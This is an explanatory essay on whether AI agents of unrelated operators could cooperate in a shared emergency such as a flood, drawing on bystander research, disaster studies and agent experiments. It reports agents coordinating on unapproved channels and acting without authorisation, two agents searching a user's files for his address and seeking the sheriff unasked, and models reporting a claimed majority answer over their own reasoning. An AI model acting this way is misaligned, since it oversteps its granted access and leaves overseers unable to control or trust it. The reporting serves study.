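# Cooperation in a Shared Emergency Between AI Agents of Unrelated Operators

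## What a shared emergency asks of separately built agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools or machines, with little human direction. Where a chatbot would only suggest a courier, an agent can compare several, book one, pay, and change the booking if the van breaks down. Many agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines an agent as a language-model-powered entity that plans and acts towards a goal over many iterations. The broader definition also covers driverless cars and delivery drones, whatever software runs them.

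Companies and individuals now run such agents in the same streets, markets and computer networks, mostly independently of one another. Sometimes something goes wrong for all of them at once. Whether agents that weren't designed to work together could then help one another is a question of engineering, incentives and law, and discussing it requires a few clearly defined terms.

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it, sets its task and limits, and is responsible for it. Shapira and colleagues call the human in this role the owner, as distinct from the provider, the company that supplies the underlying model. Operators are unrelated when no common owner, contract or chain of command covers the situation. A hospital and a courier firm may be unrelated even if they rent the same model from the same provider. Two firms with a parcel delivery contract are also unrelated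 in a flood, unless the contract covers floods.

A shared emergency is a sudden threat to several parties that none of them can remove alone and that does more harm the longer they delay. Floods and regional blackouts qualify, because they leave the affected parties no time to meet and negotiate. A burst pipe in one office does not qualify, because the office can call a plumber. Nor does a shrinking fish stock, which threatens every boat in a harbour but slowly enough for the owners to negotiate.

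Coordination means making actions fit together. Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. They can pass on either side, but if both swerve to the same side they block each other, even though their interests don't conflict. A "keep right" rule solves this problem. Cooperation means acting for a shared benefit, or for someone else's, when it is possible to act only for oneself. Suppose one of the robots now finds a rival firm's machine broken down across a fire exit, and can push it clear but will deliver a parcel late if it does. A "keep right" rule doesn't help here, because the right action is obvious and the only doubt is whether the robot will accept the delay.

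Agents have had trouble working together even in ordinary conditions. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that agents that collaborated performed much worse than a single agent given the same total workload.

### Four agents in a flood

In this invented case, a river floods a city district at night. The water knocks out the power and most of the mobile network, though a few masts still carry short messages at long intervals. Four agents are active in the district, each with its own operator.

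| Agent | Operator | Can offer | Is short of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone agent, steering a dozen delivery drones | A courier company | Flight over the water; camera views of the streets | Power to recharge the drones |
| Supply agent, releasing stock from a hospital's store | The hospital | Small oxygen cylinders and medicines | Transport; news of who needs what |
| Building-management agent, running pumps, locks and lifts | The firm that manages an apartment tower | A dry roof; a large back-up battery | Warning of how fast the water is rising |
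| Household assistant, handling a family's shopping and appointments | The family | The address of a relative on an electric oxygen machine, and the hours left in its battery | Oxygen |

No agreement among the four operators mentions floods, but together their agents have most of what a decent response would take. The supply agent could release a cylinder, a drone could carry it, the tower could recharge the drone on its roof, and the drone's camera could show the building agent how far the water has come. Each agent also has its own job, which competes with the response. The hospital's wards may need those cylinders by morning, the courier has paid deliveries waiting, and the tower's battery is keeping the basement pumps running.

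### The steps of a joint response

Getting the cylinder to the relative takes five things.

1. *Recognise the emergency.* To the drone agent the flood first appears as a string of failed deliveries and lost connections. If it files these as ordinary faults and retries every ten minutes, it will still be retrying at dawn.
2. *Accept the cost.* Whoever moves first spends battery charge, stock or paid time. Each agent does best if another one moves, a pattern that game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma: one player's costly act saves everyone, so each prefers that another should do it.
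3. *Believe the request and be allowed to answer it.* A message from an unknown sender asking a hospital to hand over oxygen looks much like an attempt at theft. Even if the supply agent rates the message as genuine, the hospital may have barred all releases to outsiders, and the pharmacist who could lift the bar is on the wrong side of a dead phone line.
4. *Divide the work.* Willing agents can still send three drones to the same roof and none to the hospital.
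5. *Share what is scarce.* The tower's battery has become a common-pool resource, a stock that many can draw on and that each unit taken reduces for the rest. If the drones drain it, the pumps stop and the next drone to land stays on the roof.

The response succeeds only if all five steps do, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole response succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. At 80% per step, the figure is about 0.33. These percentages are made up, but the same calculation applies to any others, and if one step has no chance of succeeding, neither does the response. The calculation also holds for a different order of steps, which real agents might use, for instance by settling who does what before anyone agrees to bear the burden.

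When a step fails on a normal day, a person can tell the agent what to do. The flood removes much of that help, and some evidence suggests that agents rely on it heavily. Shapira and colleagues ran agents for two weeks in early 2026, giving them email accounts, persistent memory and their own machines. The agents readily fell back on asking their human operators for detailed instructions, even one that had been told to act autonomously. The researchers placed them at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, meaning they could carry out well-defined sub-tasks but could not reliably recognise when a situation exceeded their competence and hand it to a human. The researchers note that faulty scheduling software may explain part of the result, and newer models may do better. An agent that behaved this way in the flood would wait for an answer from an operator it could not reach.

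### Willingness and preconditions

If the drones stay on the ground, an onlooker cannot tell whether the drone agent put the courier's deliveries first or never received the message. Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish between such explanations in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They argue that how far agents cooperate depends on how much they want to and how much access they have to the preconditions for cooperation. "Want" here is shorthand for observable choices, such as what an agent gives up for another when it could keep everything.

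An agent may be willing in this sense because it values another agent's success for its own sake, or only because the two have matching goals that its help advances. Perrault and Wilder expect the first kind of agent to keep helping once the agents' interests diverge, even to its own disadvantage, and the second kind to stop. In the flood, this difference could determine whether the drone agent still flies for the hospital after its own depot is safe.

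The preconditions for cooperation include a means of communication, a reputation system that makes past conduct count in later dealings, and commitment devices, such as contracts, that let agents bind themselves in advance. Another is predictability. Agents that are sufficiently alike may need few messages, because each can work out what the other will do.

Most of the five steps depend mainly on preconditions. An agent needs information to recognise the emergency, some way to check a request before believing it, and a channel to the others, or at least good guesses about them, to divide the work. Willingness matters most in accepting a loss. Sharing what is scarce takes both, since the drone agent must be willing to leave some charge in the tower's battery and know how much the others have drawn.

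The two quantities overlap in places. A reputation system counts as a precondition, but it also makes agents readier to help by rewarding help. Permission fits the scheme less well, because the simulated agents in Perrault and Wilder earn their own upkeep with no human directing them, whereas the hospital's agent acts within limits the hospital has set. That agent could be willing, well informed and in contact with the others, and still have no authority to release a single cylinder. For agents with operators, authority must also be a precondition.

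Sorting the failures matters because they need different fixes. Training the drone agent to be more generous won't help if the request never arrives. When every agent on the radio link is waiting for another to go first, making the link more reliable won't get them to act.

### What can serve as evidence

The best evidence would be a record of how agents acted in a real emergency, such as a flood. A short search of research preprints and news reports in October 2026 found no documented case in which general-purpose agents (those that take on many sorts of task, unlike a driverless car) from unrelated operators faced a real emergency together. Only two of the eight queries were about that exact question, and the rest were about related cases, so the search could have missed one.

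*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) sketches an earthquake response in which a lead agency's mobile command post runs specialised agents on local computers, passes requests to neighbouring agencies and keeps high-stakes decisions under human control. The design is for agencies that expect to work together, and nobody has yet tried it in an earthquake. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* summarises a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which identified 1,179 AI products on sale that could be useful in emergency management. Most of them do not help with coordination across the field's essential task areas, and most need a continuous internet connection, which the flood has cut off.

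Among general-purpose agents, the closest thing to a case comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a post of 30 January, under an agent's name, warning other agents about a skill (an add-on that an agent can install) that stole login credentials. The skill threatened agents belonging to many different people. It is hard to know who wrote the warning, because a security hole let humans post as any agent on the platform, as *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts. Li also measured how regularly accounts posted, reasoning that an agent left to itself wakes on a schedule, while a human prompts it at odd times. By that test, 15.3% of the active agents looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found a broader pattern, in which potentially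 risky instructions were more likely to draw replies enforcing some norm. Humans may also have written those replies, and a warning takes almost no effort to write, so neither finding is much evidence of whether agents would accept a loss to themselves.

The nearest physical case was a real emergency, but it involved only one operator's machines. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and traffic signals went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they could also ask remote staff to confirm a choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some waited in traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds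 that mobile networks also failed, and that outside experts suspected the cars had lost contact with remote staff, which Waymo did not confirm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is hard to reconcile with Axios' figure of about 1,000 for the whole fleet. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The mayor telephoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars' removal. By Waymo's account, the cars had the right rule but had trouble getting human confirmation, which in the flood case belongs to the step of being allowed to act.

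Everything else is a substitute for the missing case, and each substitute answers a different part of the question.

Simulated games give agents invented choices with invented stakes. Their advantage is that a researcher can change one condition, such as whether others will learn of the agent's decision, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Perrault and Wilder use this method to try to separate willingness from preconditions. They also warn that a new role or a new framing of the task can dramatically change a current model's behaviour, so a generous choice in a game is weak evidence that the model would choose generously in a real flood.

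*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares two incidents from 2026 in which groups of OpenAI's agents, without any approved means of coordinating, found a channel that still worked and organised themselves on it. The incidents show that agents can improvise a channel and shared conventions outside a staged game. They are weak evidence of how agents from unrelated operators would behave, because these agents came from one developer and their similarity may largely explain their coordination. Simon also had to rely on published accounts, since OpenAI has kept the fullest transcripts sealed. His most useful observation for the flood is that agents can coordinate well while holding false beliefs or acting without authorisation. The four agents might divide the work perfectly and fly the cylinder to the wrong street, or fly it to the right one after taking it from a ward that needed it.

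Older machines with agreed rules provide the opposite kind of evidence. Airliners of competing companies carry collision-avoidance units that exchange signals and settle within seconds which aircraft climbs and which descends. This works without goodwill because engineers and regulators decided beforehand what counts as an emergency, who may act and who does what. Such systems show that machines of unrelated operators can act jointly in danger. However, they cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and the San Francisco cars showed that a confirmation request can still delay machines that have a good rule.

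Human disasters provide by far the richest record of strangers facing real emergencies together. Simon summarises decades of research as showing that when the usual channels fail, people turn to whatever channel remains, form new groups and make sacrifices to help strangers. They are often quick to correct false rumours too, if they can check them. This record shows what a working response among strangers contains, but not that agents will produce one. Language models learned from human writing, and Simon has little doubt that the individual behaviours come from there, but he treats the idea that agents have inherited a human way of acting in a crisis as an assumption not yet demonstrated.

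## How human strangers come to help one another in emergencies

Most introductory psychology textbooks describe the bystander effect, in which each witness to an emergency becomes less likely to help as the number of witnesses grows. Research on it began after a 1964 murder in New York that, according to a newspaper, 38 people watched without intervening. Later researchers questioned that report, but many experiments have since found the effect.

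### Why witnesses hesitate

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) seated each student alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone and said they would discuss the strains of college life over an intercom. Every other voice was a recording. An automatic switch opened one microphone at a time, so a student could not talk to the other listeners or hear their reactions. The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he stammered, begged for help, choked and went quiet, and the line cut off 125 seconds into the turn. The experimenter had promised not to listen in, so a student who wanted to help had to leave the room and find somebody.

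The main thing the researchers varied was how many other people the student believed were listening.

| Group, as the student understood it | Students | Reported before the cut-off | Time to report | Chance that at least one witness reports by the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two: the victim and the student | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| Three: one other listener | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
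| Six: four other listeners | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. Everyone who thought they were the only witness eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Nobody who stayed seated for the first three minutes got up later. Yet the students who never got up were concerned. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still torn when the experiment ended. The students said that the presence of others had made no difference to them, which is inconsistent with the figures.

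Darley and Latané's main explanation is diffusion of responsibility. A lone witness bears the whole duty to act and all the blame for not acting. When five people are listening, each bears only a share, and each can assume that someone else has already gone for help. Witnesses who cannot communicate cannot easily check that assumption.

Another mechanism works only when witnesses can see each other. Someone unsure whether smoke means fire checks how the others are reacting. The others are doing the same with straight faces, so everyone takes everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. This could not happen over the intercom, but Latané and Darley produced it in a companion experiment by letting smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. In five of eight groups nobody reported the smoke, although it grew thick enough to make them cough, and some students blamed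 a leaking air conditioner. Witnesses who misread each other's calm need one person to say aloud that something is wrong, whereas those who are leaving responsibility to each other need to know whose job it is to act.

Embarrassment alone may be enough to cause a bystander effect. The mathematical model in Ng and Clifton (2026), *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, produces one without anyone shifting responsibility onto others. It assumes that each onlooker has a probability *r* of disapproving if a person steps in, so with *N* witnesses the chance that at least one disapproves is *s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. If disapproval hurts *x* times as much as approval pleases, stepping in is worthwhile only while *s* is below 1/(1 + *x*). With *r* = 0.12 and *x* = 2, the threshold is one third. The person then steps in with three witnesses present, when *s* is about 0.32,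 but not with four, when it is about 0.40.

Ng and Clifton built the model for awkward, harmless situations, such as offering a bus seat to a passenger who may be pregnant. They note that the effect weakens or reverses when the danger is plain and the witnesses are competent to deal with it. Shared emergencies are often like this, so the seizure experiment could be a poor guide to them.

### What security cameras recorded

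*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined street conflicts recorded by public security cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Of 1,225 recordings, the study used 219 that showed a conflict between at least two people with no police there at the start. The conflicts ranged from animated arguments to serious violence. Bystanders counted as intervening if they tried to calm things down, for instance by stepping between the people in conflict, pulling one away or comforting the victim.

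At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and this rate did not differ significantly between the three countries. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by about 1.1. A rate of 90.9% is odds of about 10 to 1, so one more bystander would raise the odds to 11 to 1 (91.7%), and ten more would raise them to about 26 to 1 (96%).

The definition is generous, since a single open-handed gesture counts. But the recordings had no sound, so the researchers missed everyone who only shouted or said they were calling the police. The cameras stood in city centres full of bars, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The link between the number of bystanders and help is a correlation, so it may have other causes.

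These findings are consistent with the seizure experiment, because Darley and Latané measured how likely each witness was to act, while Philpot and colleagues measured how often at least one person did. If each of *n* witnesses independently acts with probability *p*, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Darley and Latané give this formula, and it produces the last column of the table. If five witnesses each have a 31% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as the 85% chance for a lone witness.

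The street recordings fit the same pattern. On average, fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present intervened, but the victim usually got help. Individual bystanders may also have been less reluctant to help than in the laboratory, because they could see the danger and anyone who stepped forward, but Philpot and colleagues did not test this.

Having more witnesses did not make up for the delay, however. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one witness had about an even chance of having been helped, while a victim with five witnesses had none. In a flood, the comparable delay may last hours. Having at least one helper is also not enough in a shared emergency, which a single volunteer can't end.

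### How common danger turns strangers into a group

The witnesses in these studies saw someone else in trouble, whereas passengers in a bombed train are all in trouble together. Older theories predicted that such passengers would panic, or that only people with existing ties, such as families, would look after each other. *The mass psychology of disasters and emergency evacuations*, a review of the research, calls mass panic a myth and describes crowds in disasters as typically orderly and cooperative.

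The leading explanation rests on social identity, the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group. *The role of social identity processes in mass emergency behaviour* (2018), a review by the psychologist John Drury, describes how an emergency can create this identity among strangers. The explosion gives passengers who were strangers a common fate, since they face the same smoke and the same blocked door. This leads them to see themselves as one group, "us in this carriage", which gives them a motive to help one another. They also come to expect help from the others, so a passenger can ask for it, or stop for an injured person without fearing that everyone else will rush past. These expectations make it easier to coordinate and give people confidence that the group can cope.

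The best-known evidence comes from the London bombings of 7 July 2005, when suicide bombers attacked three Underground trains and a bus, killing 52 people. Some survivors had to look after each other until the emergency services reached them. University of Sussex researchers interviewed survivors in the following months, and recall in the university's *7/7 and the promise of community resilience* that help was common and selfishness relatively rare, apparently rarer than in an ordinary rush hour. Much of the help was small. One survivor remembered a man at the top of the stairs politely gesturing "you first".

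Interviews like these are stronger evidence that people helped than of why they did. Survivors may have felt united with their helpers because they had been helped. In *Everyone for themselves?*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher tried to identify the cause more closely by comparing survivors who had identified strongly with the crowd to those who had not, but they had only 21 interviews. According to the University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation*, shared identity predicted helping and grew out of the emergency. In one case, football fans' sense of unity grew to include everyone in danger.

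*The antecedents, consequences and trajectories of shared identity* (2020), a doctoral thesis on an earthquake and a flood, found that the strength of people's shared identity depended on how severe the disaster was, how united they had been before it, how much unity they saw around them and how much time had passed. Shared identity could fade quickly or last, depending on whether people still shared a fate, or at least remembered sharing one. In a slow emergency, it may therefore fade before the emergency is over, for example if the water drops at one end of a flooded district and the two ends no longer share a fate.

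### An experiment with football shirts

In *Identity and Emergency Intervention*, Levine, Prosser and colleagues (2005) tested the link between group membership and helping in a controlled experiment. They recruited 45 male students who supported the football club Manchester United and had each fill in questionnaires about supporting it. Each student then walked alone to another building, supposedly to watch a film. On the way, a jogger working with the researchers slipped on a grass bank in front of him, clutched his ankle and cried out. The jogger wore a Manchester United shirt, a shirt of the rival club Liverpool, or a plain one. Three hidden observers recorded whether the student at least stopped to ask if the jogger needed help.

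The researchers then repeated the experiment with 32 other Manchester United supporters, but this time the questionnaires asked about being a football fan in general.

| Jogger's shirt | Helped after questions about Manchester United | Helped after questions about football fans |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester United | 12 of 13 | 8 of 10 |
| Liverpool | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Plain | 4 of 12 | 2 of 9 |

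The questionnaires seem to have widened the students' sense of their own group to include the Liverpool supporter but not the man in the plain shirt. The experimental groups are small, and the observers knew which shirt each student would see, which could have biased their judgement. The table also leaves out students who did not notice the fall, five of whom were in the first experiment's Liverpool condition. Counting all such students as non-helpers gives 12, 3 and 4 out of 15 for the three shirts in the first experiment, so the pattern holds.

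Because the students were not in danger themselves, the experiment supports only the later part of Drury's sequence, from shared group to helping. The evidence for the earlier part, from common fate to shared group, still comes mainly from survivors' accounts. The experiment also gives reason for caution about appeals to a common identity, because even a wider group excludes some people, who may get no more help than before.

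### The boats of 11 September 2001

The closest human counterpart to agents with unrelated operators may be the boat crews of New York harbour, who worked for many different owners, unlike passengers in a train carriage, who act for themselves. After the attack on the World Trade Center, the subway stopped, the road tunnels closed, and crowds gathered along the shore of lower Manhattan. The disaster researchers James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf reconstructed what followed in their 2016 book *American Dunkirk*. Nobody had a plan for evacuating Manhattan by water, but the crews of some ferries and other boats began taking people off on their own initiative. Later that morning the Coast Guard called by radio for all available boats, and tugs, sightseeing boats, dinner cruisers, pilot boats and private craft joined in. Estimates of how many people they had carried by evening vary, but run to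 several hundred thousand.

Many of these operators were unrelated in the sense used here, and some competed for the same passengers every day, but they had a lot in common. The crews knew the piers and currents, listened to the same radio channels, and often knew each other's boats. Captains were used to making decisions without asking an office. Seafarers also have an old custom, and in many situations a legal duty, of helping people in danger on the water, so a captain who dropped the day's work to help could expect the owner and other crews to approve. The Coast Guard's call also signaled publicly that help was welcome.

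So the evacuation owed something to common danger and a good deal to the work the crews did before it. Most of what they improvised extended skills they already had. Tugs aren't built to carry passengers, but their crews could hold one steady against a sea wall while people climbed aboard.

Disaster researchers use the term "convergence" for the movement of people, messages and supplies towards a disaster area. Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson described it in the 1950s, with much of their attention on the problems it causes, such as well-meaning arrivals blocking roads and unwanted goods filling warehouses. Convergence on the harbour went well partly because there was room for many boats and there were professionals to direct them. Boats that stayed away left few traces, so it is easier to establish who came than what share of those who could have come did so.

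### What agents lack, and what they have instead

In the human cases, helping depends on bodily danger, visible distress, shared training and the prospect of praise or blame. For AI agents, each of these factors is either different or absent.

The flood can destroy the courier's drones and cost the courier money, but it can't drown the agent that steers them, which may run on a server in another city. The four agents share a fate of a sort, since they depend on the same failing power supply and network, but the evidence from human emergencies concerns people who were afraid for themselves. It gives no grounds for expecting a shared power cut to make a program treat its neighbours as its own group. The shirt experiment is more encouraging, because a few minutes of paperwork changed whom students counted as part of their group, even though they were in no danger. An operator could try the equivalent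 by writing into an agent's instructions that every agent in the flooded district counts as a colleague. Experiments on agents would be needed to show whether this changes what they do.

Bystanders in the street can see distress directly, as when a punch lands. The supply agent receives only a line of text with an address and the number of hours left in a battery, which looks much like any other order and is just as easy to invent. The students who failed to report the seizure remained agitated about it, and some might have acted if someone had told them what to do. An agent that has classified a request as outside its task, however, moves on to the next one unless its software keeps the request open.

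Agents may be better placed than human strangers because many of them run on the same few language models. They start with much the same knowledge of floods and oxygen cylinders, although that isn't the same as having worked a harbour together for years. But similarity also makes additional witnesses less useful. The 84% chance of help from five reluctant witnesses holds only if they decide independently. Five copies of one model that receive the same message and always make the same choice give the victim a 31% chance, because either all of them help or none does. For real agents the chance would fall somewhere between these figures, since their instructions and information differ.

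*Praise and blame.* A boat captain who helped could expect thanks, while one who stayed in port would have had to face the other crews. Darley and Latané's students worried about looking foolish if they overreacted and about feeling guilty if they did nothing. Praise or blame for an agent's conduct falls mainly on its operator, and affects the agent only if somebody changes its training, its instructions or its record with others. In one respect, blame should be easier to assign to agents than to people. Software can log which agent received a request and when, so an agent can't go unnoticed as one of five listeners on an intercom could. But a log only helps if someone reads it and counts not helping as a failure. If the courier's managers check only for late parcels and unauthorised flights, the drone agent has good reason to stay on the ground.

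## Recognising an emergency and knowing that others recognise it

Before the drone agent can weigh a late parcel against a neighbour's oxygen, it has to infer from failed deliveries and lost connections that there is a flood. It must first infer that the cause lies outside its own equipment, so others probably have the same trouble, and then that some of them need something it could provide. An agent that makes only the first inference might conclude that the whole district has lost its mobile network and simply reschedule the parcels.

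### From a failed delivery to a flood

In the flood, each agent has only part of the evidence. The building agent detects water in the basement, the household assistant detects a power cut, and the drone agent has lost contact with the masts along the river. Each observation has an ordinary explanation, such as a burst pipe, a blown fuse or a network fault, but together they point to a flood. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact, even if no member knows it alone. They distinguish between fact discovery, which turns distributed knowledge into something at least one member knows, and fact publication, which makes a fact common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone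 knows it, and so on without end.

Discovery can fail because an agent's sensors cover too little. The supply agent reads only stock levels and order forms, which don't directly show a flood. Discovery can also fail because the task description doesn't mention outsiders. If the drone agent's instructions cover only customers, addresses and delivery times, it may classify a camera image of people stranded on a roof as a blocked landing site. And an agent with no model of what the others are doing can't interpret their silence. When the building agent stops replying, its battery may be dead, it may be busy with the pumps, or it may already have called for help on everyone's behalf.

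Current agents seem to be weak at noticing what needs doing. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed models in small teams where the team needed something done that was nobody's job and that nobody asked the model to do. In one task, the model worked as a buyer for a university. A supplier announced that prices would rise by 9% on Monday, and a colleague on leave had an approved order of £18,640 planned for that day. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the colleague's order and placed it in time. In another task, about a surgery list with a patient allergic to latex, Opus caught the problem, while Astra never opened the colleague's list. Both models could do both tasks when they worked alone with all the facts.

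In a closer study of six models, the model never noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Workload also mattered, which is relevant because a flood makes everyone busy. Three of the models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days but in 72% on busy days, when they had their own work and routine items kept arriving.

These agents were teammates doing mostly office work, so the 73 out of 76 is poor evidence that agents would make real sacrifices for strangers. The failures to notice are probably more likely to generalise, because a colleague's order was one click away in a shared queue, while the relative's oxygen machine appears nowhere in the drone agent's workspace.

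### Missed emergencies and false alarms

An operator could make its agent quicker to suspect an emergency, but the agent would then raise more false alarms. The number of extra false alarms depends on the base rate, which is the share of suspicious events that are real emergencies. Suppose the drone agent meets 10,000 bursts of faults over several years, and 100 of them (1%) come from real emergencies. The hit rate is the share of those 100 that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 9,900 harmless bursts that do.

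| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Cautious | 70% | 1% | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| Sensitive, and a second agent must independently agree | 81% | 0.25% | 81 | about 25 | 77% |

The figures are invented to illustrate a general pattern. The sensitive setting catches nine emergencies in ten, but about 85% of its alarms are false because harmless bursts are much more common than emergencies.

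Compared with the cautious setting, the sensitive one catches 20 more emergencies and raises 396 more false alarms, or about 20 for each extra catch. It is the better choice if missing an emergency does more than about 20 times as much harm as a wasted response. That is easily true when the response is a short message asking a neighbour whether its power is out too, but it may not be when the response is to ground the whole fleet for a night. A sensible agent would use a low threshold for quick checks and a higher one for disruptive action.

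The courier may also set the threshold higher than everyone else would want, because it bears the loss from every false alarm its agent raises, while the harm from a missed emergency falls mostly on other people.

The bottom row of the table appears to offer the best trade-off on the assumption that agents make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they share a model or have lost contact with the same mast.

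### Two agents and a sleeping user

A widely shared story from October 2026 illustrates the false alarm, though it rests on one person's account and screenshots, which nobody appears to have verified. According to NDTV's *I Love You* (2026), a self-described AI researcher who posts on X as "Grok's Therapist" had two agents on a laptop, both built on OpenClaw. This open-source program lets a language model act through a person's files and chat apps. The user had been ill for several days, and the agents had that information. One night the user went to bed without telling them. Around 11 pm one agent messaged the other to ask whether it had heard anything, and a six-hour search followed.

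The user reported that each agent sent more than 60 messages, and that the agents searched the laptop's files for contact details and found the user's home address. Heute's *KI-Agenten sorgten sich um schlafenden User* adds that they looked up the sheriff's office number but could not call it or complete the emergency services' contact forms. One message asked the user, if asleep, to reply with an emoji on seeing it.

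If the account is accurate, the agents did several things that the flood would require. They treated silence as possible evidence of danger, consulted each other and looked for outside help without being told to. But they got the base rate wrong. Someone who goes quiet at 11 pm is nearly always asleep, and a few days' illness doesn't change that much. Asking the other agent didn't help, because it had only the same silence to go on and became alarmed too.

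The false alarm did little harm, mainly because the agents could not make calls. The Tribune's *‘60 messages in 6 hours’* reports that the user has since enabled calling, so another false alarm could bring the police to the user's home. Both agents served the same person, so the case provides little evidence about how agents of unrelated operators would behave.

For recipients, the number of messages an agent sends is a poor guide to whether something is wrong. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports a software engineer's account of how his OpenClaw agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, with no emergency mentioned. Deciding whether to believe a particular request is a separate problem that arises later.

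### When the others are said to agree

An agent that has correctly recognised an emergency may still drop that conclusion if the others seem to have reached a different one. The people who sat in a smoke-filled room because everyone else looked calm made this mistake. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports the closest test on language models, with 22,500 runs across GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

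In each run, the model had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through a long system log. The prompt always opened with a wrong identifier, presented as an unverified guess. The researchers varied the description of the model's peers, and in some runs they mentioned none. In others, they told the model that one, two, three or five named AI models would review the answer, although no reviewers actually ran. With two or more reviewers, the prompt also included the claim that they had all already agreed on the wrong identifier. The researchers set the puzzle among texts from three existing tests, used only as background: questions for a general assistant (GAIA), software problems (SWE-bench) and conversations (Multi-Challenge).

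| Model | Background | No peers | One peer, no stated view | Two peers, said to agree on the wrong answer | Five peers, said to agree on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Assistant questions | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software problems | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | Conversations | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Assistant questions | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
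| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software problems | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Conversations | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Assistant questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Software problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Conversations | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

The percentages are the share of correct answers. When the prompt claimed a consensus, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell far more than Gemini's, while Claude's hardly changed. On the software texts, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong identifier in 74% of runs with two peers. On the other texts, it often gave neither the correct answer nor the wrong one.

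The scores also depended on which models made up the supposed group. On the assistant questions, Gemini scored 64% when all five peers were Gemini models and 80% when all five were GPT models. GPT-5.4 did worse with GPT peers on the software texts but better with them on the assistant questions, so models do not always defer most to their own family.

Shehata and Li also compared the models' final answers with their written reasoning. With five peers on the software texts, only 37% of GPT-5.4's answers were right, but its reasoning still cited much of the evidence, scoring 71% on their measure. They conclude that models sometimes work out the correct answer and then report the majority's. However, the measure counts only the evidence a model writes down. On the assistant questions with no peers, GPT-5.4 scored just 21% even though all its answers were correct.

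Shehata and Li conclude that language models are subject to an "algorithmic Bystander Effect". They recommend limiting the number of reviewing agents, mixing model families, placing the most authoritative reviewer last and checking the reasoning as well as the answer. "Conformity" would be a better name for most of what they found. Mentioning one peer with no stated view changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine rows. In five of the six affected rows, accuracy was lowest with two peers and recovered somewhat with more, a pattern that a larger audience alone would not produce. However, the experiment can't fully separate conformity from a bystander effect, because no run had several peers without a stated consensus.

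The study tests how models reason when told a majority's answer. It doesn't test whether they help in emergencies, since nobody in it needed rescuing and the right answer required no sacrifice. It does suggest that an agent in the flood could fail to recognise the emergency because of what other agents report. If three agents report "network fault, no action needed", a fourth whose camera shows water in the street may go along with them, depending on which model it runs on. Agents could reduce this risk by sending observations before conclusions. The others can compare a report like "Water 40 cm deep in the basement at 01:10" with their own readings, which makes a false consensus harder to form.

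### Why acknowledgements never settle the matter

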